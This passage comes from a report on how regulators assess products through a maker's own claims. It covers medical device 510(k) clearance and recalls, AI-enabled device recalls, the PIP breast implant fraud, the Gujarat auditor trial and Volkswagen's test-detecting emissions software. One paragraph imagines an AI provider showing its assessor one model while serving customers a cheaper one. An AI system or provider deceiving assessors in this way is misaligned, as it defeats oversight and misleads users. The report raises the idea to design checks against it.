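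Suppose the first scan reader in such a chain finds 95% of tumours, and reviewers treat a new one as equivalent if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After seven more generations, a scan reader that finds only 81% could be on sale, even though every device in the chain passed review. This drift is not inevitable, since competition may push makers to improve their products. A reviewer could catch it by also comparing each new device with the first one.

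Metal-on-metal hips show what can happen when nobody tests the finished product on patients. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 versions of the hip socket. Makers could claim equivalence to pieces of earlier devices, so a new hip could combine parts that had never been used together in a patient. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the two metal surfaces in ASR hips wore against each other and released tiny particles into patients' blood.

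About 13% of patients with an ASR XL hip in England and Wales needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. Australia's joint replacement registry reported high rates of repeat surgery for ASR hips in 2007, a year before the American clearance. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide in 2010.

A device can still be cleared through a chain of predicates that includes a recalled one. Zargar and Carr found that 12 of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that had been recalled for flaws in design or materials. The 12 did not necessarily have the same flaws, since a later maker may have changed the part that failed. But the FDA lists only a device's immediate predicates, and the recalled mesh was on average three generations back. Zargar and Carr suggest that the agency publish the full family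 trees so that reviewers can see such links at once.

### Do cleared devices fail more often than approved ones?

Critics of 510(k) often cite a 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls of the most serious kind from 2005 to 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a research review by Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), reports that 80 of those recalls (71%) involved devices that had come through 510(k). But Shapiro notes that about 98% of devices that need a review before sale take the 510(k) route, so their share of serious recalls is smaller than their share of reviewed devices.

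Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed every device that entered the market by either route from 2008 to 2017:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious kind of risk | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

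Cleared devices made up 97% of recalled devices because they outnumbered approved ones by 91 to 1, but an individual approved device was more likely to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues found that, among devices not yet recalled, approved devices had first recalls at 2.7 times the rate of cleared ones. This hazard ratio rose to 7.3 for the most serious recalls.

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. One study of 20 large companies found that recalls were 11.5 times as frequent for cleared devices as for approved ones, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. The study counted 7,789 approved devices from those companies alone. Dubin and colleagues think such studies probably counted PMA supplements, which are applications to change a device that already has approval. Counting each change as a new device makes the recall rate for approved devices look much lower.

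Their own method may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. They counted only original approvals, but the FDA records a recall under the original approval even if a later change caused the fault. The count for an approved device can therefore include recalls of many versions. When a maker significantly changes a cleared device, the new version needs its own 510(k) and counts as a separate device.

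Neither figure shows which kind of review works better, because the two kinds cover different devices. The riskiest devices, such as implanted pacemakers, go through premarket approval, and the FDA often requires further studies of them after they go on sale, which can reveal more faults. A fair comparison would need similar devices to go through both routes.

The recall rate for cleared devices has stayed close to Dubin and colleagues' figure. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that makers have recalled 5,355 (11.1%) of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. Rates vary widely by type, even within plastic surgery, from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants, although there were only 41 implants.

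### Does a recalled predicate predict another recall?

Comparing cleared devices with one another avoids some of these problems. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a recall of the most serious kind from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had cited a predicate with a serious recall of its own.

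That 44% means little without knowing how often other devices are cleared on the basis of such predicates. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared new devices by whether their predicate had a serious recall. Those whose predicate had one were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves as those with a matched predicate that had none (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

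An inherited flaw is only one possible reason that a device may be recalled when its predicate was too. Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, and matching may not fully remove such differences. In one count that Kramer and colleagues cite, defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 31 of 118 serious recalls. A company with poor quality control may also cite its own earlier product and then repeat its mistakes. For an inspector choosing what to examine, though, the cause matters less than the prediction. A recalled predicate is an easily checked warning sign that already appears in many public files.

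A study of more than 35,000 devices also found a link, though a weaker one. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that devices citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices citing none. Devices with newer predicates also had more recalls, perhaps because faults take time to appear. The three recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before they were recalled, while the median predicate in a sample Shapiro examined was under four and a half years old. Makers may therefore often cite a device before its problems are known.

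### What happens to AI-enabled devices?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through 510(k), to FDA recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly double the share that Lee and colleagues cite for all cleared devices. Still, only 3.4% of AI devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with all cleared devices may exaggerate the difference because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device cleared in 2023, for example, had not had time for a late recall.

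Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among the 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in August 2024:

| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
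|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was almost three times as high where information was missing as where a study existed. The gap shrank after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, leaving a hazard ratio for missing information of 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). This interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no link. Ren and colleagues still report a higher risk because their model gave it a probability of at least 80%, a lower threshold than most medical research uses.

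Hardware seems to matter more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Some of these recalls were for problems like faulty electrical parts or packaging, which have little to do with AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may account for part of their 2.8 figure.

The two studies also cover largely the same devices and recalls, so their findings are not independent. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model that predicts recalls at the time of clearance, found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data, so it is not independent evidence either. Together, these results give an authority a reason to look first at AI devices without a clinical study, but they do not show that requiring a study would prevent recalls.

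### Which errors never lead to a recall?

When a scan reader misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody may connect the later diagnosis with the software.

Errors that affect one group of patients are especially easy to overlook. Suppose a device that reads scans finds 95% of tumours in most patients but only 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of cases. If a hospital uses it on 100 patients with tumours, it will miss about 6.5 tumours instead of the 5 its makers promised. Doctors are unlikely to notice that difference, even though patients in the smaller group face four times the risk of a missed tumour.

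A clinical study could reveal this before sale, but only if it reports results for each group. Of the 505 AI-enabled devices with a clinical study, 29% had results by sex and 23% by age group, according to Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. These results are often missing partly because they require many patients. To measure a detection rate of about 95% to within two percentage points, a maker needs roughly 460 patients with confirmed tumours, and as many again for each group it wants to measure separately.

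Recall counts can also miss faults that makers know about. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so a maker that quietly fixed a dangerous error would look the same as one with nothing to fix. Counts of serious recalls also depend on how the FDA classifies each recall. The agency put a March 2010 recall of one ASR hip socket in its middle category (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 100 Acetabular Implant 44mm*, 2010), so a study limited to the most serious category would leave it out.

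### Approving software changes in advance

Filing a new 510(k) for every significant change works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker improves every few months. Predetermined change control plans avoid repeated filings by letting the FDA approve future changes along with the device. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

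Suppose a company that makes software for reading medical scans expects to retrain its model every three months with images from new hospitals. In its plan, the company would specify what the retraining may change, which images each new version must be tested on and what score it needs. If a version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. It would generally need a new submission to have the software look for a second disease that isn't in the plan.

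Over three years this maker could replace 12 submissions with one. Total work would fall by less than that, because reviewers have to judge a method for testing versions that do not exist yet, which is harder than judging a finished product. They also have to decide whether the test images will still represent patients three years later. Inspectors should then check, after the device is on sale, that the maker has followed its plan. An authority that used such plans to cut its reviewers without adding inspectors would in effect be letting makers certify every later version themselves.

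Unlike ordinary updates, the plans make the maker commit to a pass mark before it knows how the new version performs, so it can't choose an easier test afterwards. An inspector can ask for the results of each update and compare them with the plan, which is a much narrower task than assessing the device afresh.

The FDA has also considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. The recall data relevant to this are mixed. In Dubin and colleagues' study, radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher risk of recall than orthopaedics, the reference group, but its devices included a lot of hardware. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 4.3% among AI-enabled radiology devices, slightly below the average for AI devices.

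### Is the shortcut worth its misses?

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the American government, reviewed the 510(k) system at the FDA's request. It concluded that finding a device substantially equivalent to an older one cannot ensure that it is safe and effective, and it recommended replacing the system. The logic of that conclusion is hard to dispute, because showing that a new device is as good as an older one proves little if nobody has tested the older device.

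Defenders reply that most cleared devices cause no known trouble. One study that Kramer and colleagues summarise found that 99.6% of 19,873 clearances from 2005 to 2009 did not lead to a safety recall. That figure is too favourable, because devices cleared in 2009 had less than a year to fail. But even in Dubin and colleagues' longer study, 89% of cleared devices had no recall, and 99.2% had no recall of the most serious kind. Recalls cover only the faults that somebody found and acted on.

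Shapiro's better argument is that reviewers should spend their time on what is new in a device. If the FDA has already examined a knee implant, reviewers learn little from studying it again, while a new coating could well cause problems. In premarket approval, the FDA generally can't use one company's data to assess another company's device without permission, so each maker has to start over. Shapiro adds that reviewers often ask for extra data when earlier devices of the same type have caused injuries. The FDA can also move a whole type of device into Class III, as it set out to do in 2014 with some meshes for pelvic surgery, after many patients had already received them.

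Replacing clearance with approval would also require far more staff. Moving a tenth of the 2013 clearances to premarket approval would have added about 290 applications to a system that approved 44 that year. In one sample of 31 applications, the average review took almost 17 months.

Delay can harm patients who need a new device, though the evidence on this is thin. Kramer and colleagues cite a comparison in which devices that needed premarket approval reached Europe about three years before the United States, while the gap for cleared devices was about four months. The comparison covered companies that were easy to reach, its methods were unclear and its sponsors had ties to industry. It also didn't measure patients' health. Patients may have been better off without some of the devices that reached Europe early. Of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five had European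 approval.

Premarket approval does not guarantee strong evidence either. Only 27% of 123 studies that supported approvals of heart and blood vessel devices assigned patients to treatments at random. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the study of the ASR hip, wants high-risk devices to go through randomised trials as well as premarket approval, according to UCSF (2013).

The evidence supports a narrower change than scrapping the system. Clinical studies are most valuable for devices whose faults appear slowly and are hard to reverse, such as hip implants and surgical meshes. Removing a faulty implant takes another operation, whereas a surgeon can simply stop using a faulty laser. For simpler devices whose faults show up quickly in a laboratory, comparison with an older model probably misses much less.

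### Could "similar to an approved system" work for AI?

The shortcut relies on the assumption that similar designs behave similarly, which is often reasonable for physical products. Shapiro points out that reviewers can usually consider a device's parts separately, such as by checking that its materials are harmless and its wiring is safe. AI systems are harder to divide this way. Two scan readers with the same purpose and type of model may fail on different patients if their makers trained them on images from different hospitals, and a written comparison of their designs would not show this.

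The behaviour of AI systems is much easier to compare than that of hip implants. An authority can't test two hip implants in the same joint, but it can run two scan readers on the same thousand images in an afternoon and see exactly where they disagree. Equal average scores would not be enough, because two systems that each miss 5 tumours out of 100 could be missing the same five or, between them, ten different ones. The second case deserves a closer look.

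An AI authority could therefore keep the shortcut but compare the new and older systems by their test results. It would run both on cases that makers have never seen and require results for each main group of patients or users. The new system would also have to reach a fixed minimum score, to prevent quality from slipping a little with each comparison. The authority would record which older system each maker cited, so that a serious fault in one would trigger a check of its descendants. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would help with faults that appear only in use.

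These tests would cost money to build and maintain. The authority would need new cases regularly, because makers who took a test repeatedly could learn what it contains. It would also need people who can establish the right answers, such as radiologists who know from later biopsies which scans showed a tumour.

The approach suits scan readers and other systems with one narrow task and a known right answer. It would work less well for a hiring tool, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. It would be weakest for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because users can ask almost anything, and two chatbots that agree on a thousand test questions may differ on the next one. Such a chatbot would also have trouble finding a predicate, because the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. The first maker to win authorisation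 would probably need to supply much more evidence of its own. The quality of that evidence would matter greatly, since later makers could cite the product as their predicate.

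## What do private assessors paid by the maker miss?

In the United States, the FDA's own staff decide whether a medical device may go on sale. The EU leaves most such decisions to assessors called notified bodies, which the maker chooses and pays. This lets an authority supervise a few dozen assessors instead of thousands of makers. But an assessor that refuses to approve a client's device may lose that client's next contract.

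### How a notified body works

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of public control over these private assessors. Each member state has one accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that checks whether assessors are competent and keeps monitoring them. The state also designates assessors for particular kinds of product and notifies the European Commission of its choice, which is why they are called notified bodies. The AI Act uses them for only some AI systems, mainly certain biometric ones and those in products that already need outside assessment.

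The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* describes the main procedure for the riskiest medical devices under the EU's previous rules:

1. The maker applies to a notified body of its choice.
2. The body audits the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product. This includes a visit to the premises.
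3. The body reads a file describing the product's design, manufacture and performance, and can ask for more tests.
4. If the product and the procedures meet the rules, the body issues certificates, and the maker can use the CE mark.
5. The body makes periodic follow-up visits. It can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the maker stops complying.

Most of this work examines documents and procedures. An auditor might check that a factory has a rule for buying only approved materials, that staff know the rule and that a few orders followed it. A product test would instead analyse a finished item taken from a shop or hospital. An audit can reveal careless habits that would affect thousands of items and that testing a few items might miss. But audits rely on the maker's own records, so they work much better against carelessness than against fraud.

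### How a breast implant maker deceived its assessor

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Its design file listed a gel from the supplier NuSil. From October 2002 PIP used a different gel in many of its implants, according to the criminal investigation cited in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the substitute was industrial-grade silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous.

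PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group. It renewed its approval of PIP's quality system three times, the first in the month the substitution began. In March 2004 it approved the design of the gel implants, about 17 months after PIP started using the other gel. Reading the design file more carefully would not have exposed the fraud, because the file described the approved gel.

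TÜV carried out 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the regulations, according to the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The German courts considered eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of which TÜV had announced in advance. TÜV never ordered an inspection of the implants.

If half of the implants contained the wrong gel, and a laboratory could tell the two gels apart, testing only five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one bad implant. TÜV would have needed to take the samples from hospitals or distributors, since PIP could have handed over five good ones.

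The purchasing records also showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, even though that year it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

The fraud came to light because doctors noticed abnormally high rupture rates, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). In March 2010, two months after TÜV's last check, inspectors from the French health products agency visited PIP and found that many implants did not match the approved file. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and a French court eventually convicted its managers of fraud.

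About 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French agency counted more than 7,500 ruptures and 3,000 other adverse effects. Some of those ruptures would have happened even with sound implants. More than 18,000 French women had their implants removed, many probably as a precaution, as the health ministry had recommended.

### What must an assessor look for?

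TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong gel if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

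In 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a maker's business records. They did have to be alert, and to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), adds that notified bodies are there to protect device users, but national law decides when patients can claim damages from the bodies.

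An assessor who has to act only after seeing evidence of a problem has a reason not to look for any. French courts reduced this problem by deciding that evidence the auditors already had counts. The Cour de cassation found that TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The auditors should have noticed it at their November 2004 audit, more than five years before the French agency's inspection.

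TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to separate this gel from seven others that PIP bought from NuSil, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That is a fair point about a year with somewhat low purchases, but much less convincing for 2004, when there were none.

A second ruling, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes other warning signs. PIP had repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, and at one point the auditors could not check its complaints database. The auditors played down these problems, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to the company. TÜV said that PIP had corrected each problem and that much of the evidence of closeness dated from after 2006.

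TÜV also argued that PIP's reported rupture rate had stayed at about 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, similar to other makers' rates, and had risen only in late 2009. If so, incident reports would have given an assessor little reason to investigate PIP during most of the fraud, although PIP's gel purchases were already a reason to do so.

The Paris court of appeal had no doubt that a surprise visit would have uncovered the industrial gel, because staff would have had no time to prepare. TÜV called this a mere assertion, and there is no way to test it now.

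Holding an assessor liable for damages could make it more careful, but in this case liability took years to establish. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation reopened the case in 2018. Two appeal courts found against TÜV in 2021, and one of them, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), set provisional payments of up to €6,000 per patient. The Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV was at fault but sent back the question of when TÜV's liability began. Earlier that year a court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 30,000 French patients received that average, the bill would be almost €500 million. That gives an assessor a strong reason to be careful if its managers expect to be held responsible more than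 a decade later.

An AI provider could do something similar to PIP by showing its assessor one model and then serving customers a smaller, cheaper one. A review of the provider's procedures would probably not show this. An assessor could test the product through an ordinary customer's account and also compare the number of requests the provider handled with its computing bills.

### Can a maker shop for a lenient assessor?

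In 2012 journalists from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a fictitious metal-on-metal hip implant. They based its file on DePuy's ASR hip, which the company had recalled two years earlier, and approached several notified bodies. A Slovak body indicated it was willing to approve the design. The journalists never had a factory for it to inspect, so the test doesn't show that the hip would have reached patients. It also doesn't show how often notified bodies fail, because the journalists were looking for a weak one.

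A dishonest maker would keep applying to assessors until one approved its design. Suppose there are ten assessors and each would reject a dangerous design 90% of the time. A maker that can apply to only one has a 10% chance of approval. If it can try all ten, and their decisions are independent, its chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The EU's current rules make this harder, since a maker can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and has to disclose earlier refusals.

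Outsiders also find it hard to tell which assessors are lenient. In a British study that Kramer and colleagues summarise, researchers asked the makers of withdrawn or recalled devices for the data behind them, and only 2% of the makers supplied any. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body treated clinical data as commercially sensitive. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) set out to compare European and American evidence for heart devices in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*. They could not see the evidence the notified bodies had seen, so they had to use assessments that Austria had made when deciding whether to pay for the devices.

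### Do devices that Europe approves first fail more often?

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for device type, company size and other differences, the devices approved first in Europe had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of those approved first in the United States (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2).

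This does not show that private assessors miss three times as much as public ones, because all 309 devices had a CE mark and so had gone through the European system. The 77 in the comparison group differed in that the FDA had ruled on them first. That could help because the FDA turned away bad devices, or because makers with stronger products were more willing to apply there early.

The European group also included 103 devices that had no American approval. Some of these may have been too weak to submit for it, although Hwang and colleagues adjusted for this. The American check was also not always strict. Of the devices approved in both markets, 40% reached the United States through 510(k) clearance, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. For those devices, the typical gap between the two approvals was one month.

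The sample is also unusual. Hwang and colleagues had no complete European list to draw from, so they searched for public announcements, which favours devices that companies chose to publicise. Heart devices made up 79% of the sample. Kramer and colleagues cite a cruder comparison that suggests a smaller difference. The EU had an estimated total of about 105 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009, close to the American number, even though Europe had approved more devices.

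Patients in Europe often got new devices sooner and so probably encountered more of the devices' faults. The study is therefore better evidence about early access than about who should assess devices.

### What did the EU change after PIP?

The Schmitt judgment left companies unsure whether notified bodies still needed to make surprise visits, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*. Two months later, in 2017, the EU replaced its medical device rules with a regulation that settled the question. It requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on product samples, as well as ordinary follow-up audits every year. A lead auditor normally can't audit the same maker for more than three years in a row.

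The regulation also tightened control over the assessors. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join the national authority when it examines a notified body, which makes it harder for a lenient country to designate a lenient assessor.

One surprise visit every five years is still rare. A maker that begins to cheat just after one may not get another for five years. If visits come exactly five years apart, a fraud that starts at a random time would run for about two and a half years on average before a visit, compared with the more than seven years that PIP's fraud lasted.

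Stricter control also left fewer assessors. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and only about 20 had one when the rules took effect in May 2021. Makers of older devices had to queue for new certificates, and some warned that they would withdraw products instead. In 2023 the EU gave makers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Devices approved under the old rules therefore stayed on sale years longer than planned, which delayed some of the reform's benefit.

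In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules, partly by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The PIP case suggests that this change might do little harm, since TÜV renewed PIP's certificates repeatedly without noticing the fraud. Weakening the surprise visits or the product tests would do more harm, because those are the parts of the reform that could have caught the fraud.

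### What happens when the maker no longer chooses the assessor?

Nobody has tested the European reforms against a control group. The best evidence on private assessors comes from Gujarat, the Indian state that also hosted the trial of extra pollution inspections. Since 1996 its high-pollution plants have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator.

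*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found the Gujarat scheme "largely corrupted" despite good formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

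The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
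- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the ordinary scheme, where auditors did not expect it. This allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys:

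| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The change was especially clear for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors in the ordinary scheme reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but rechecks showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of these auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

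Some audit firms worked in both schemes at the same time and reported more honestly where the reform applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference. The same people, with the same training and certificates, behaved differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone might check their work.

Pollution also fell at plants in the reformed scheme. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the ordinary scheme. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary scheme account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

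The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to those just above it. Accurate audits therefore reduced harm only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. An AI authority that collects honest reports but doesn't act on them should expect a much smaller reduction in harm.

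Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and the people doing the rechecks might have colluded with the auditors had it run longer. About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and the reform did not change that.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than the fairness of a hiring tool, because two laboratories can measure the same chimney with the same instruments. But for AI systems with a clear test, a recheck could be cheaper than in Gujarat. The provider would have to keep the version the assessor examined, and an authority could repeat a random fifth of the tests without sending anyone to a factory.

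Random assignment would need some adjustment for complex products. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years when a client's business takes a long time to learn. That probably applies to large AI providers too, including developers of the most advanced models if they have to undergo outside audits.

### Delegating checks to the maker's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work. They know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, and the agency could not easily replace them. But they rely on the maker for their salaries and careers, so they depend on it more than an outside assessor hired for one contract does.

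Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own staff, and some of the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. A US House committee later blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight, and in 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work.

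The crashes show how much a regulator depends on the maker to tell it when a design changes. Delegation may not have caused the mistake, since FAA engineers with the same incomplete information might also have missed it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Regulators have adopted many safeguards against lenient assessors, but the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces misses |
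|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and rechecks, used together | A randomised trial, in which false reports fell by about 80% |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Suggestive. Auditors reported higher readings as soon as it began, but nobody assigned it at random |
| Rechecks alone | Tentative. In the ordinary scheme, auditors reported more accurately after a recent recheck of a client |
| Higher fees alone | None, and Duflo and colleagues expect little effect without rechecks |
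| Certification and limits on years with one client | No causal test. Gujarat had both, and 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant |
| Unannounced visits and product tests | Judges' view of what would have exposed PIP, but no trial |
| Joint assessments of notified bodies | No causal test |
| Liability to patients | No causal test. The PIP payments came too late to affect the audits in question |

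A safeguard may work even if it hasn't been tested in trials. Common sense alone makes a strong case for surprise visits, because they give a maker little time to hide problems. But the EU relies most on measures from the lower half of the table, and it still lets the maker choose and pay its assessor.

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. Assessors and their clients both have reasons to resist that arrangement, and paying assessors from a central fund would require a fee or levy. Random rechecks are a more modest first step because they can work alongside existing contracts, though an assessor known for leniency would still attract clients. An authority that can't recheck every assessor in the first year could choose some by lottery, which would also let it measure how much rechecks improve assessors' reports.

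## Can approving one vehicle stand for every copy sold?

European car regulation also relies on outside laboratories, but a public authority makes the final decision. One type approval covers every copy of a design, which keeps the cost per car very low but means that a mistaken approval affects every copy too.

### How a car gets its approval

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure for cars, vans, lorries and buses. In outline:

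1. The maker chooses a member state and sends its approval authority a file describing the design.
2. A technical service, usually a laboratory that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles. One type can include several variants and versions, so a few vehicles have to represent them all.
3. If the results meet the rules, the authority issues a certificate, and the other member states must accept the type.
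4. The maker gives each car it builds a certificate of conformity, which declares that the car matches the approved type.
5. The authority checks that the factory keeps building what it approved.
6. Once the cars are on the road, the same authority tests some of them for emissions, and market surveillance authorities in every member state make checks of their own.

A small country can approve cars for the whole continent. Sweden's programme for testing used cars covers designs from 13 manufacturers, including Kia's Slovak company, Hyundai's Turkish one and Ford's Australian one, according to Lindell's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2026), written for the Swedish Transport Agency. Relying on one country's approval saves 27 countries from repeating the same tests, but it also lets makers seek out a lenient authority, much as device makers could seek out a lenient notified body. The European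 Commission therefore now assesses the authorities' procedures and re-examines a random sample of their recent approvals.

An approval is a good guide to a customer's car only if that car matches the tested sample and the sample behaves on the road as it did in the test. Factory checks test whether cars match the sample. For a long time, European law had no routine check of on-road emissions.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

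Until 2017, approval tests for car emissions in Europe took place in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers at a mild temperature while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The fixed pattern made results comparable between cars, but because every maker knew it, the test was also easy to recognise.

Volkswagen's engine software tracked signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a setting that released far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs.

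The usual checks could not have caught this. The laboratory measured the sample car correctly, and its emissions were below the limit. Factory checks would have shown that later cars matched the sample, since they carried the same software. Used cars would also have passed the laboratory test, however many were tested. European law already banned defeat devices, but makers did not yet have to give authorities a full description of when their software changed the emission controls.

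American approval missed the software too. Carmakers in the United States certify their own compliance with safety standards, but for emissions they need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a car. The EPA had issued one for Volkswagen's diesels.

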